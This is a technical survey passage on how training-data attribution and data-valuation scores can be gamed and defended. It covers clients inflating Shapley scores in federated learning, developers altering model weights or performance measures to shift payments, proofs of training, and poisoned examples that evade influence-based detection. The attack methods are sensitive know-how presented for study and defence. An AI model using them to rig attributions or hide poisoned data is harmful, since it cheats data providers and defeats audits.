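| Both company batches | +1/3 | 16 | 16 |
| One company batch (two such runs) | +1/6 each | 10 | 16 |
| One company batch and the club's (two such runs) | −1/6 each | 16 | 10 |
| The club's batch | −1/3 | 10 | 10 |

When the weight is positive, the company wants a good result, so it secretly trains on both batches. When the weight is negative, it wants a bad result, so it spoils its data, which in this example leaves only the benefit of the club's batch. The company's score rises to 16.67 and the club's falls from 6.33 to 2.33. The finished model is the same as before, so the real gain is exactly 1 and the unmatched gain is 1.32.

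The same trick threatens every rule that satisfies the linearity axiom. Zheng and colleagues prove that any such score is a weighted sum of model performances like the one in the table. Data Shapley, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out are all linear. Even leave-one-out is vulnerable, because when the server leaves out one of the company's batches, the company still trains on the other and can do it badly. A linear rule is immune only if its weights are zero wherever a client trains on part of its data.

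Hiding each group's composition from the clients does not solve the problem, because a client can estimate whether the weight is positive or negative on average. The attack would fail if the server could collect the data and run the scoring itself, but federated learning is meant to avoid collecting the data.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three clients on seven tasks involving tables, images and text. They used three kinds of federated training, in which clients send either model parameters, processed features or predictions. They repeated each experiment 15 times. Beta Shapley is a variant of Data Shapley that gives different weights to groups of different sizes.

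| Average change (from Zheng and colleagues) | Data Shapley | Leave-one-out | Beta Shapley | Banzhaf value | Truth-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's score | +77% | +97% | +85% | +51% | 0% |
| Other clients' total | −90% | 0% | −35% | −71% | 0% |

These are symmetric percentages, which usually means the change divided by the average size of the old and new values. By that definition, +77% means the score rose to about 2.25 times its original value, so the attack is stronger than it first appears.

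False scores can also damage later models. When the server kept only the blocks of data with above-average Data Shapley scores, the attack lowered the next model's performance by 8.3% on average, and by more than a third in some tests on one text task.

### A truthful rule and its conditions

Zheng and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley, which scores each client by its Shapley value, with whole clients as the players. The calculation uses only runs in which every participating client uses all its data. A second Shapley calculation divides each client's score among its own blocks of data. Every run that includes a client has a positive weight in its score, so a client never gains from doing badly. It also can't secretly add data that the server told it to leave out, because the runs that determine its score already use all its data.

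Zheng and colleagues prove that honesty is then each client's best strategy on average, given its beliefs about what the others will report. The proof assumes that each client believes its full data set is the best it could train on. They argue that a client with better data would already have used it in the real training, because this would earn it more. That is plausible when using the better data has no drawback for the client. But the seed company may have photographs that it has no right to license for the app, or that it does not want a competitor to benefit from. It could use these only in the scoring runs, which would raise its score without affecting the finished model.

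The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in any of the 21 combinations of task and training method tested. This follows from the design, since the attack changes only runs that have zero weight in a client's total. A test with an adaptive attack, in which clients use better data in the scoring runs, would be more informative.

Zheng and colleagues describe Truth-Shapley as "the best or near-best" for selecting data when there is no attack. On average it comes close to Data Shapley, but not on every task. When the server kept the above-average blocks of handwritten digits, the next model reached 67.7% accuracy with Truth-Shapley and 77.9% with Data Shapley in one version of the test, and 64.4% and 78.6% in another.

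Truth-Shapley also brings back the problem of false accounts, because its client scores are group Shapley values, which reward a provider for splitting its collection across accounts. The faithful rule of Lee and colleagues removes that reward but gives weight to runs on part of a client's data, which the overvaluation attack exploits. The faithful rule is the only one that satisfies their five axioms, and it fails the test for truthfulness, so no rule can satisfy all five and also be truthful in this sense. A developer who uses Truth-Shapley therefore needs another way to establish who owns each account.

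Truth-Shapley does not prevent latent optimization either, because the generated images are used in the real training as well as the scoring. The federated Shapley value has no separate scoring runs to exploit, but a client can still influence the updates being scored.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* addresses participants who submit duplicated or noisy data to raise their own rewards or to keep others from benefiting. Sim, Fan and colleagues present their mechanism as the first that provably combines fair rewards with an incentive to be truthful.

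## Manipulation by the party that trains the model

The plant app's developer can change attribution scores without altering any photographs, because it trains the model that the scores describe. Chhavi Yadav, Ruihan Wu and Kamalika Chaudhuri showed how in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, a September 2024 preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026), also covers only logistic regression.

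In this threat model, the developer manipulates only the model. The training data and test cases stay fixed, and the developer applies the influence formula honestly. The developer might favour the seed company in return for a share of the extra payment. This motive is strongest where nobody can alter the data, as with DNA records, because changing how the records rank is then the only way to earn more from them.

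### Searching for a convenient model

The developer first trains an honest model with weights $\theta^\star$, then looks nearby for weights $\theta'$ that rank the chosen photograph higher:

$$\min_{\|\theta'-\theta^\star\|\,\le\, C}\;\; -\,s_{\theta'}(z_{\text{target}})\;+\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}s_{\theta'}(z)$$

Here $s_{\theta'}(z)$ is the influence score of photograph $z$, summed over all the test cases, and $S$ contains the photographs that currently outrank the target. If the target scores 2 and three photographs above it score 5, 4 and 3, which average 4, the objective is −2 + 4 = 2. The developer reduces the objective by raising the target's score or lowering the other three, and each photograph that falls below the target drops out of $S$.

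The limit $C$ on the distance between the two models is a proxy for a limit on accuracy loss. A larger $C$ gives the developer more models to choose from but lowers accuracy, so Yadav and colleagues tried several values and measured the resulting accuracy.

The search needs the gradient of the scores with respect to the weights, which is hard to compute because the scores depend on the inverse of the curvature matrix $H$. The objective can be written as $v_1^\top H^{-1}v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are sums of test and training gradients. At each step, the search computes $u_1=H^{-1}v_1$ and $u_2=H^{-1}v_2$, holds them fixed, and differentiates $v_1^\top u_2+u_1^\top v_2-u_1^\top H u_2$, which has the same gradient as the objective but does not require differentiating an inverse. For a model with 206,000 parameters, a step took 7 GB of memory, whereas the direct calculation did not fit on a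 12 GB graphics card.

The experiments used three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images; Oxford-IIIT Pet, with 3,680 pictures of cats and dogs; and Caltech-101, with 6,941 pictures of objects. A pretrained network turned each picture into 2,048 features, and Yadav and colleagues trained and attacked only a linear classifier on those features. For each data set, they picked 50 random training pictures and tried to move each one to the top of the ranking, using a separate altered model for each picture.

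Their baseline was loss reweighting, in which the developer makes the model train on the target picture more often.

| Data set and honest accuracy (from *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*) | Moved to first place, accuracy within 3 points | Moved to first place, no accuracy limit | Moved into top 300, accuracy within 3 points | Loss reweighting, top 300, accuracy within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
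| CIFAR-10, 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 76% | 0% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet, 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 88% | 10% |
| Caltech-101, 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 74% | 8% |

Loss reweighting never moved a picture to first place. It moved every Pet picture into the top 300 only when there was no limit on the drop in accuracy, which was 87.3 points. A likely reason is that a model that trains more on a picture learns to classify it correctly, which shrinks the picture's error and therefore its gradient and score.

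On two of the three data sets, the success rates for first place and for the top 300 were identical. If the attack could move a picture at all, it usually moved it to first place. Pictures that started with very high or very low scores were the easiest to move, because their scores changed most when the weights changed.

When the goal was to move a picture into the top 10 while keeping accuracy within 3 points, raising that picture's score succeeded for 44% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Also lowering the scores of the pictures already in the top 10 increased the success rate to 60%. The photographers whose pictures are displaced have changed nothing, just as when a provider alters its own data.

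A 3-point loss of accuracy on Caltech-101 raises the error rate from 5.1% to 8.1%, an increase of more than half. The developer's customers might notice, but a photographer probably would not, because the developer releases only the altered model and nobody outside sees the unaltered one. The results don't show how often the attack works when the accuracy loss must stay below, say, half a point.

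Yadav and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the "Rashomon effect", the existence of many models that behave almost alike but depend on different training examples. The influence formula may make this worse, because its inverse curvature matrix gives the most weight to directions in which the training data barely constrain the model, where the parameters can change with little loss of accuracy.

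The developer may want to promote a provider's whole collection instead of a single picture. Yadav and colleagues define success as the fraction of the target pictures that reach the top $k$, and report that it rises with the number of targets and falls as $k$ grows. The fall is hard to reconcile with the definition, since a larger $k$ can only make it easier for each target to get in. The pattern makes more sense if the figures are the fraction of the top $k$ places that the targets fill, which is close to the compensation share.

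The altered model's scores do not describe the effect of any retraining. The developer found that model by searching for one with the desired scores, so retraining with the ordinary recipe, with or without the picture, would not reproduce it. The photographs and their effect under the ordinary recipe are unchanged, so the real gain is 1 and none of the score gain reflects an increase in their effect.

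### Pictures that cannot reach the top

The attack never reached 100% success, even with a large $C$. Yadav and colleagues prove that for any $k$, there are data sets in which no choice of logistic regression weights puts a particular training example in the top $k$.

The construction uses a single test case with one feature, such as spots inside the flower, and the label "foxglove". The training set contains $k$ exact copies of this test case, one picture with the same label but the opposite value of the feature, and other pictures that do not involve the feature. Training on a copy always pushes the weight on spots in the direction that helps the test case, and training on the opposite picture always pushes it the other way. Helpful examples have positive scores in this reference, so under every possible model the copies score above zero and the opposite picture scores below zero, ranking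 below all $k$ copies.

The paper treats a high score as a sign of value, but the minus sign in its formula gives the highest scores to the examples that raise the test loss. The theorem holds with either sign. But if the experiments used the formula as printed, the attack moved images into the ranks of the most harmful examples. A payer who wants to know how easily images can be moved into the most helpful ranks should therefore check the code first.

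The theorem gives a payer little reassurance, because it proves that immovable examples exist in specially built data, not that they are common among real photographs. The failures in the experiments could be immovable pictures, or the search could have got stuck, as searches of this kind often do. On CIFAR-10 with no accuracy limit, starting the search from five random points instead of one raised the success rate from 80% to 90%.

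### Scaling the weights

A developer that only wants to disturb the scores, without promoting anyone in particular, can use a much simpler method and multiply every weight by the same positive number. A logistic regression model chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of the features. Multiplying the weights by 3 triples the sum but doesn't change its sign, so every predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same.

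The influence scores do change, because the gradient of each training example contains an error factor, the probability the model gives to the wrong class:

$$\text{error factor} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The margin $m$ is the weighted sum, counted as positive when the model picks the right class. The scaling changes a correctly classified picture's margin from 2 to 6 and lowers its error factor from 0.119 to 0.0025. It changes a misclassified picture's margin from −1 to −3 and raises its error factor from 0.731 to 0.953. The ratio of the misclassified picture's error factor to the other's therefore rises from about 6 to about 385.

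The scaling can reverse a ranking. Suppose the correctly classified picture's features overlap with those of a user's photo ten times as much as the other picture's do. With a gradient dot product, the ratio of the correctly classified picture's score to the other's is 1.19 to 0.73 before the scaling and 0.025 to 0.95 after it. With a full influence function, the scaling also changes the curvature, so the result depends on the rest of the training data too.

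Yadav and colleagues tested scaling on a method for making models fairer. The method calculates influence scores on a base model, uses them to weight the training examples, and trains a new model on the reweighted data. Fairness here means a small demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the positive prediction. The data sets covered income, rearrest and credit risk, with groups defined by gender, race and age respectively.

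When the developer scaled the base model, the final model was less fair in all three cases, by up to 16% on the demographic parity gap, while its accuracy stayed similar. The gap did not grow steadily with the scaling factor. This makes no difference to the attack, because an attacker can try many factors and needs only one that works. But the 16% is the largest of several irregular results, so it will be high partly by chance, and one of the data sets has only 200 people in its test set.

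Scaling is easy to detect with measures other than accuracy, because it makes the model overconfident. For the two pictures above, the average loss rises from 0.72 to 1.53. A buyer who records the test loss as well as the accuracy would see the change without access to the training data. The targeted search is harder to detect this way, because it moves the weights only a short distance. Yadav and colleagues report only the accuracy of the models it produces, so the change in their loss is unknown.

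### Why invented scores are easier to catch

The developer could save itself this trouble and simply make up the scores. Yadav and colleagues argue that an auditor with the model's weights could catch this by choosing test cases and asking for the scores. The reason is that in the influence formula, the part that depends on the training picture is the same for every test case:

$$\text{score}(z,z_{\text{test}})\;=\;\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top M_z,\qquad M_z=\tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

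The auditor doesn't know $M_z$, but can work it out from enough of the developer's scores. Suppose the model has two parameters, and the developer gives a training photograph scores of 0.25 and 4 on test cases with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then $M_z$ must be (0.25, 4), and the score on a test case with gradient (2, 1) must be 2 × 0.25 + 4 = 4.5. If the developer reports 3 instead, they made up at least one of the three scores.

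This rank check needs as many independent test cases as the model has parameters, plus some more to test the prediction. That is feasible for a model trained on a small table of customer data. For the 206,000-parameter classifier, the auditor would need more than 206,000 test cases, each with a score for every training picture. The check is infeasible for a large language model. An honest developer who approximates the influence formula by random sampling would also fail an exact comparison, so the auditor must allow some error.

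The check catches scores made up one at a time, but it also misses a developer who scales down all of one provider's scores by the same factor. For example, if the developer halves the photography club's scores on every test case, this replaces $M_z$ with $M_z/2$ for the club's photographs. The developer's answers remain consistent with each other, so the auditor finds nothing. To detect the change, the auditor would need to calculate $M_z$ independently, which requires the training data.

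### Checking that training has finished

Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences against the altered model but test neither. One is to check whether the model is at least at a local minimum of its training loss, as the influence formula assumes. At a minimum, the training gradients add up to zero. In logistic regression with a strictly convex loss, this happens at only one point, so any model the developer has moved away from that point will fail the check, including a scaled one.

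To run this check, an auditor needs the model's weights, the training data and the exact loss. The loss has to be fixed in advance, because the developer could otherwise declare one that weights the training examples differently and is minimized by the altered model. With these, an auditor of a small logistic regression could also retrain the model and compare the two.

A check for zero gradient would also reject honestly trained deep networks, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists uncertain convergence during fine-tuning among the reasons influence functions perform poorly on these models. An auditor would have to tolerate some leftover gradient, and a developer could add a penalty to its search that keeps the altered model within the tolerance. Deep networks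 also have many minima, so a developer could pass the check with whichever one ranks the providers the way it wants.

### Proof of training

The other defence is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly that doesn't reveal its private inputs. The developer could use one to prove that the declared training procedure produced the model, without showing anyone the photographs or the weights.

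Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built such a system, called ZkAudit. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of every training example, so it cannot swap the data later. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the examples. For each batch, the developer proves that it calculated the predictions, gradients and weight update correctly. When training ends, it publishes a fingerprint of the final weights. Anyone can then request an audit function, which the developer runs on the same data and weights, proving that the result is correct.

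The audit function can be any computation, so it could compute the influence scores. That would rule out both a secretly altered model and invented scores, including the consistent discount that the rank check misses. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did not try this, and the inverse curvature matrix would add computation.

Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one is slow. For one training step on a single image with MobileNet v2, a small image network, proving took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Proving one pass through 1,020 flower pictures at the highest precision would take about 93 hours if every picture took that long, although a developer could divide the work among machines. Accuracy on three image data sets was only 0.5 to 0.7 points lower than with ordinary training.

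| What the developer pays for (from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | Cost |
|---|---|
| Checking whether a film recommender suppresses an item, to within 1% | $10.59 |
| Checking 1,020 flower pictures for similarity to a copyright holder's work | $108 |
| Proof of training for an image classifier, within 1% of ordinary accuracy | from $282 |
| Training a film recommender twice and comparing the results | $8,456 |

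The two cheapest items are audits of a finished model, so their cost is added to the cost of proving its training. The most expensive item comes closest to measuring a real effect because it compares two complete training runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare its cost with that of the average financial audit of a large US company, which is $13 million. The cost looks less modest next to the payments at stake in a small photo app, and the developer would need another training run for each provider whose real effect it wants to prove.

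These figures are for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes of proving per training iteration on VGG-11, an image network that is tiny by current standards, and that proving every step is impractical for large language models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to training being long and often random, with each step depending on the one before. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a more feasible case, fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a large model. Schemes that pay providers for fine-tuning data could perhaps use proofs sooner than schemes that pay for the whole training set.

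Liang and colleagues avoid that computation by proving only what the finished model does. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Proving the parts of the calculation they measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, and a model altered in a way that preserves its accuracy would pass.

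Requiring the developer to commit to a model before an auditor chooses the test cases could still make attribution harder to manipulate. Yadav and colleagues optimised the ranking on half of the test pictures and recalculated it on the other half. The targets ranked lower on the second half, although many stayed in the top $k$ when $k$ was large. Committing first would therefore make it harder for the developer to put a picture in first place, but it would do less to protect a payment rule with hundreds of paid places.

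A full proof of training shows that the model followed the declared recipe, and the public random numbers prevent the developer from trying different orders of the data until it likes the result. But the developer can still train with twenty different learning rates and prove the run that suits it best. To prevent this, the developer would also have to publish the recipe before training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their system does not protect against poisoned data and that it reveals the model's architecture.

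### Choosing the performance measure

A developer can manipulate scores based on retraining without altering a model. Data Shapley and related methods need a measure of how good each trained model is, and someone has to choose that measure. Diehl and Wilson (2025) show in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that several defensible choices give the same final model but very different payments.

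Suppose the plant app also predicts how tall a plant will grow, and the developer measures the average squared error. The error is 100 without data, 25 with the club's data, 4 with the botanical garden's and 1 with both. The garden reduces the error by 96 if it comes first and by 24 if it comes second, so its Shapley score is 60, the average of the two. The club's score is 39. If a $1,000 fund is split in proportion to the scores, the garden receives $606.

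The developer could just as well take the square root, which gives the typical error in centimetres: 10, 5, 2 and 1. The two measures always agree on which of two models is better, but the garden now scores 6 and the club 3, so the garden receives $667. The developer might also decide that one provider's pictures are too few to train a sensible model, and treat a model trained on them alone as no better than having no data. Each provider then adds all of the improvement when it comes second and none when it comes first, so each receives $500. The photographs and the released model are identical in all three cases.

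Anyone who computes Data Shapley must choose how to handle small groups of training examples, because the method averages over groups of every size and some are too small for ordinary training. For example, linear regression with 100 variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. Diehl and Wilson found that a widely available data valuation package ignores groups of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the task.

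A developer can also vary the price of different mistakes. Diehl and Wilson use the net benefit of a classifier:

$$\text{net benefit}\;=\;\text{true-positive rate}\;-\;\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

With $p=0.5$, a false alarm counts as much as a correct detection, and with $p=0.6$ it counts 1.5 times as much. Few developers know the true ratio precisely enough to justify choosing one value over the other.

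Experiments on five standard data sets measured how far each person's payment could move if the developer changed one of these choices and left the rest alone. In the credit data set, changing the rule for groups smaller than a tenth of the data moved the typical person's Data Shapley payment by about five times the average payment, and some people's by as much as fifteen times. Random groups containing a tenth of the data could also gain, so the shifts did not fully cancel out within a group. When the developer discarded the lowest-scoring tenth, between 2% and 5% of examples switched between being kept and being discarded.

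Each range runs from the worst choice for a person to the best, and no single choice gives everyone their best result. Diehl and Wilson also estimated the scores by sampling, and noise in the estimates tends to exaggerate the gap between the highest and lowest. But a shift of five average payments is probably too large to be mostly noise.

Searching for the most favourable choice adds little work, because the developer can reuse the models already trained for scoring and only recalculate the performance figures. The experiments ran on a laptop in less than a day.

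The Banzhaf value is much less sensitive to how the developer treats small groups, since it gives them little weight, but its rankings moved about as much as Data Shapley's when the measure or the penalty for mistakes changed. Leave-one-out is the steadiest. It compares every reduced model with the same full model, so taking a square root cannot change the ranking, although it can change the amounts. But it has the weakness seen in the copying game, where it paid nothing to anybody whose data had a duplicate.

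This manipulation is hard to prove because none of the choices is wrong in itself. An auditor can replicate the calculation and find no error. Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties agree on the measure, that developers record how they arrived at it, or that regulators limit the options for a given field. Each works best if the measure is fixed before anyone sees the scores, since a developer who has seen them can find a reason for the version it prefers.

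### What outsiders can compute

The photography club might want to check its scores without relying on the developer. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how well an outsider can do this by training a stand-in model on the same data and running TRAK on it.

The attribution scores were evaluated with the linear datamodeling score, which comes from the usual test of retraining on random subsets of the training data. It is 1 when the attribution scores rank the retrained models' outputs perfectly. In one experiment, the developer's model was ResNet-9, a small image network, trained to tell cats from dogs.

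| Outsider's stand-in (from Zhang and colleagues) | Size relative to the developer's model | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an outsider needs to know the architecture family but not the exact settings. However, ResNet-18 did worse than a plain convolutional network, even though it belongs to the same family as the target. In a music experiment, a stand-in half the size of the developer's model scored 0.45, almost as well as an exact match at 0.46, but one with half as many layers as that stand-in scored 0.29. Knowing only that a company uses a transformer may therefore not be enough.

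Querying the developer's model helped little. Zhang and colleagues trained stand-in models to imitate its outputs. The outputs then matched more closely, but the attribution scores hardly improved. Two models can give the same answers and still have different gradients, which also makes the altered models of Yadav and colleagues possible.

Outsiders can even get some information about their scores without training a model. On a text data set, TRAK scores from the publicly available GPT-2 language model reached 0.18, and those from a version fine-tuned on the data reached 0.16. Because the difference is small, a provider with modest means could roughly estimate its scores before the developer had trained anything, and could use the estimate to choose or alter its data for a higher score.

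A stand-in is useful for checking the developer because it follows the ordinary recipe, so its scores reflect what an honestly trained model would give. A large difference from the developer's scores would be grounds for questions, but it is weak evidence. Even an exact copy of the architecture reached only 0.32 on the image task, so an honest developer's scores would often disagree with the club's. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the linear datamodeling score evaluates a training recipe in general, whereas the club's complaint would be about the particular model that the developer released.

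The biggest obstacle is access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has the complete training set, and cite transparency rules such as the EU's AI Act. But the Act asks providers of general-purpose models for a detailed summary of their training data, which is not enough to train a stand-in model. The club has its own photographs but not the garden's or the seed company's, so it cannot tell whether its pictures rank low because the developer interfered or because the other providers' pictures are better.

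## Harmful training data that attribution misses

To find out why the plant app confuses foxglove with comfrey, the developer scores every training photograph for its influence on the wrong answer, and someone inspects the highest-scoring ones. If the inspector has time for only 100 of the 10,000 photographs, they will miss a harmful one ranked 101st.

Harmful data can receive a low attribution score for two reasons. The formula may underestimate the effect of one example, or the harm may come from many examples that each have little effect. Either can happen by accident or because an attacker arranged it.

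### One example with a large effect and a low score

Suppose a model is a straight line through the origin, so its only parameter is the slope. Ten clean training examples have input 1, five with target 20 and five with target −20. The best-fitting slope is 0 because the targets cancel out. An attacker who wants the model to predict about 10 at input 10 adds one poisoned example with input 10 and target 10. Least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, now gives a slope of 100/110 = 0.909. At input 10 the model predicts 9.09 instead of 0, so the attack has worked.

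For this model, the influence function estimates the change in the slope by multiplying an example's input by its error and dividing by the curvature. The curvature is the sum of the squared inputs, 110. The poisoned example has an error of only 10 − 9.09 = 0.909, so its estimate is 10 × 0.909 / 110 = 0.083. The clean examples have errors of 19.09 and 20.91, which give larger estimates. The table compares the size of each estimate with the change in slope after refitting the line.

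| Example removed | Error | Influence estimate | Leverage | Estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (input 10, target 10) | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Clean, target 20 | 19.09 | 0.174 | 0.009 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Clean, target −20 | 20.91 | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

The poisoned example ranks last of the eleven by influence, although it has nearly five times the effect of any other example. Ranking only the examples that pushed the slope upwards would not help much, because the five clean examples with target 20 would still rank above it.

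The estimate is wrong because it keeps the curvature at 110. Without the poisoned example the curvature is only 10, so the remaining data constrain the slope much less than the formula assumes. The poisoned example also pulls the fitted line so close to itself that its error, and therefore its gradient, is small.

Leverage measures this pull as how far the model's answer for an example moves when that example's own target moves by 1. For a line through the origin, it equals the example's squared input divided by the sum of all the squared inputs, so the poisoned example has a leverage of 100/110, or about 0.909. The slope and the error happen to equal 0.909 too because of the numbers chosen here. Dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact change from refitting.

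An attacker can use leverage to lower a score without weakening the attack. A poisoned example with input 1 and target 10 would produce a slope of 0.909 and have an influence estimate of 0.826. Moving its input to 10 leaves the real effect at 0.909 but cuts the estimate to 0.083.

### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the same correction to a wider class of models. They start from the trained parameters and take one Newton step, the step that would reach the new minimum if the curvature stayed constant, using the curvature of the data without the removed example. In least squares one step is exact. In logistic regression the curvature shifts a little along the way, so the result is an approximation, but the correction is still a division by one minus the leverage:

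$$\text{rescaled influence} \;=\; \frac{\text{influence}}{1-h},\qquad h \;=\; p(1-p)\,x^{\top}H^{-1}x$$

Here $x$ is the example's list of features, $p$ is the probability the model gives one of the two classes, and $H$ is the curvature matrix summed over the training set. Because $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the ordinary formula always gives a smaller estimate than the rescaled one.

In a least-squares fit without regularisation, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples and ten parameters, they average 0.001, and the leverage correction hardly matters. With nearly as many parameters as examples, the average approaches 1, and ordinary influence estimates can be far too small for almost every training example.

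If every example had the same leverage, the correction would not change the ranking, and an inspector could use the ordinary scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins give this as the reason influence functions often rank data well but get the magnitudes wrong. They compared the estimates with the results of retraining after removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set at a time, using logistic regression on fixed features from images, emails and sound recordings. The rescaled estimates were nearly always close to the measured changes. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates ranked the removed sets in the wrong order.

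Rubinstein and Hopkins tested poisoning on a classifier that tells lorries from cars, with 9,600 training images and 2,048 features per image. The attacker picks a test image at random and adds it to the training set with the wrong label. The model has enough parameters to fit this image with only a small error, and few other images constrain it in the same direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins estimated how much removing the planted image would change the model's output for that image, and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The rescaled estimates matched retraining much better than the ordinary ones, which tended to be too low.

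They present this result only as a plot and give no detection rate. Their abstract claims that such attacks would fool detection by ordinary influence functions, but the experiment measured how accurate the estimates were, not how often an inspector would miss the picture. An underestimated poison may still rank first if everything else scores lower. The least-squares example shows that it can rank last, but not how often this happens with real pictures.

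The correction also requires the inverse curvature matrix, which can only be approximated for very large models. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the correction to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

### Harm divided among several examples

If the attacker plants the poisoned example twice, the slope rises slightly, to 200/210 = 0.952. Removing one copy and refitting lowers it only to 0.909, a change of 0.043, because the other copy is still in the training data. Removing a clean example changes the slope by 0.091 or 0.100. Even exact leave-one-out retraining now ranks both poisoned examples last, although removing them together would return the slope to 0.

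Correcting for leverage cannot fix this, because the rescaled scores are already exact for each copy. Each copy scores 0.043 and the two scores add up to 0.087, but the copies' joint effect is 0.952. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that adding up rescaled scores works for a small group of removed examples, provided that different examples mostly affect the model in different directions. Copies of one poison violate this condition because they affect the model in the same direction.

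The developer could retrain without pairs of examples, but 10,000 photographs form almost 50 million pairs, and if the attacker planted three copies, removing two would still leave one. Data Shapley avoids the problem in principle because it also measures the effect of each copy in groups that do not contain the others, but it needs far more training runs than is practical for most developers.

### Ranking by direction instead of size

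Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that influence scores often miss groups of planted examples because the examples have small gradients. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 small photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The planted zeros clearly changed the network's behaviour, since a network trained without them misclassified new zeros 47.5% of the time, close to chance, while one trained with them classified every new zero as an aeroplane.

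Across 30 trained networks, none of the four attribution methods tested, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently ranked handwritten zeros among the top five training examples for a new zero, although this should have been easy. Influence functions gave the highest scores to images of frogs.

The network learns a simple shape like a zero quickly. After training on 149 zeros labelled as aeroplanes, it classifies the last one as an aeroplane with near certainty, so the loss on that image is tiny. The planted images typically had losses several orders of magnitude below those of the ordinary photographs, and therefore smaller gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. Examples that support each other are especially prone to it, because each makes the others easier to learn.

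Their remedy, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length and compares only directions. Suppose the gradient of the wrong answer is (1, 0), a planted picture has gradient (0.01, 0), and a hard but innocent photograph has gradient (3, 4). The dot products are 0.01 and 3, so the innocent photograph ranks first. After renormalisation the scores are 1 and 0.6, and the planted picture ranks first. The version that worked best, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), adds up these similarities over checkpoints saved during training:

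$$\text{GAS}(z,z_{\text{test}})\;\propto\;\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\frac{\nabla L(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(z;\theta_t)\|\;\|\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t)\|}$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the parameters at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The early checkpoints matter because they include the period before the network has learned the planted images. In the experiment with zeros, renormalisation produced up to a 25-fold improvement in the measure of how well each method singled out the planted images, and the five highest-scored images were consistently zeros.

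Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested four published attacks. One added a short burst of noise to recordings of spoken digits, and another added small pixel patterns to photographs. The third planted 50 altered sentences among 67,349 film-review phrases, and the fourth planted 50 slightly altered but correctly labelled photographs in a set of 25,000. GAS, or a variant that renormalises each layer of the network separately, identified the planted speech and text almost perfectly and found most of the planted photographs. Both GAS and the variant did much better than the original methods.

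Renormalised scores are less suitable for setting payments, because large gradients move the model further and a score that discards their size no longer estimates the real effect. Renormalisation also does not solve every case of leverage. In the one-parameter example, a gradient can only point up or down, so the poisoned example would get the same score as the five clean ones whose gradients point the same way.

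The developer also has to know which answer to trace. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for test cases with an unusual number of very influential training examples. They reason that an ordinary answer has many weak influences and few strong ones. For each test case, they take the influence score at a fixed rank, such as the tenth highest, and measure how far it lies above the median, in units of a spread estimate that outliers cannot easily distort. An attack with fewer planted examples than that rank is much harder to detect. After finding a suspicious answer, they delete the training examples with unusually high influence on it, retrain, and repeat until the answer changes. Stopping then limits how many clean examples they delete.

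### Changing the answer and scoring again

Another way to find poisoned training images is to alter the test image. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one image that the poisoned model gets wrong and computes the influence of every training image on it. It then gives the test image a different, randomly chosen label, transforms it by blurring, rotating or recolouring, and computes the influences again. A poisoned training image supports a particular wrong label for a particular pattern, so its influence should drop sharply when both change. The influence of a clean image should change less, or in no consistent direction.

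One comparison is a weak signal, so Li and colleagues repeat it with many random alterations and flag the training images whose influence drops sharply in nearly all of them. They then retrain without the flagged images. The method needs no knowledge of the attack, but they tuned its thresholds on validation data to balance detection against false alarms. A developer who has never seen the attack may not be able to tune them as well.

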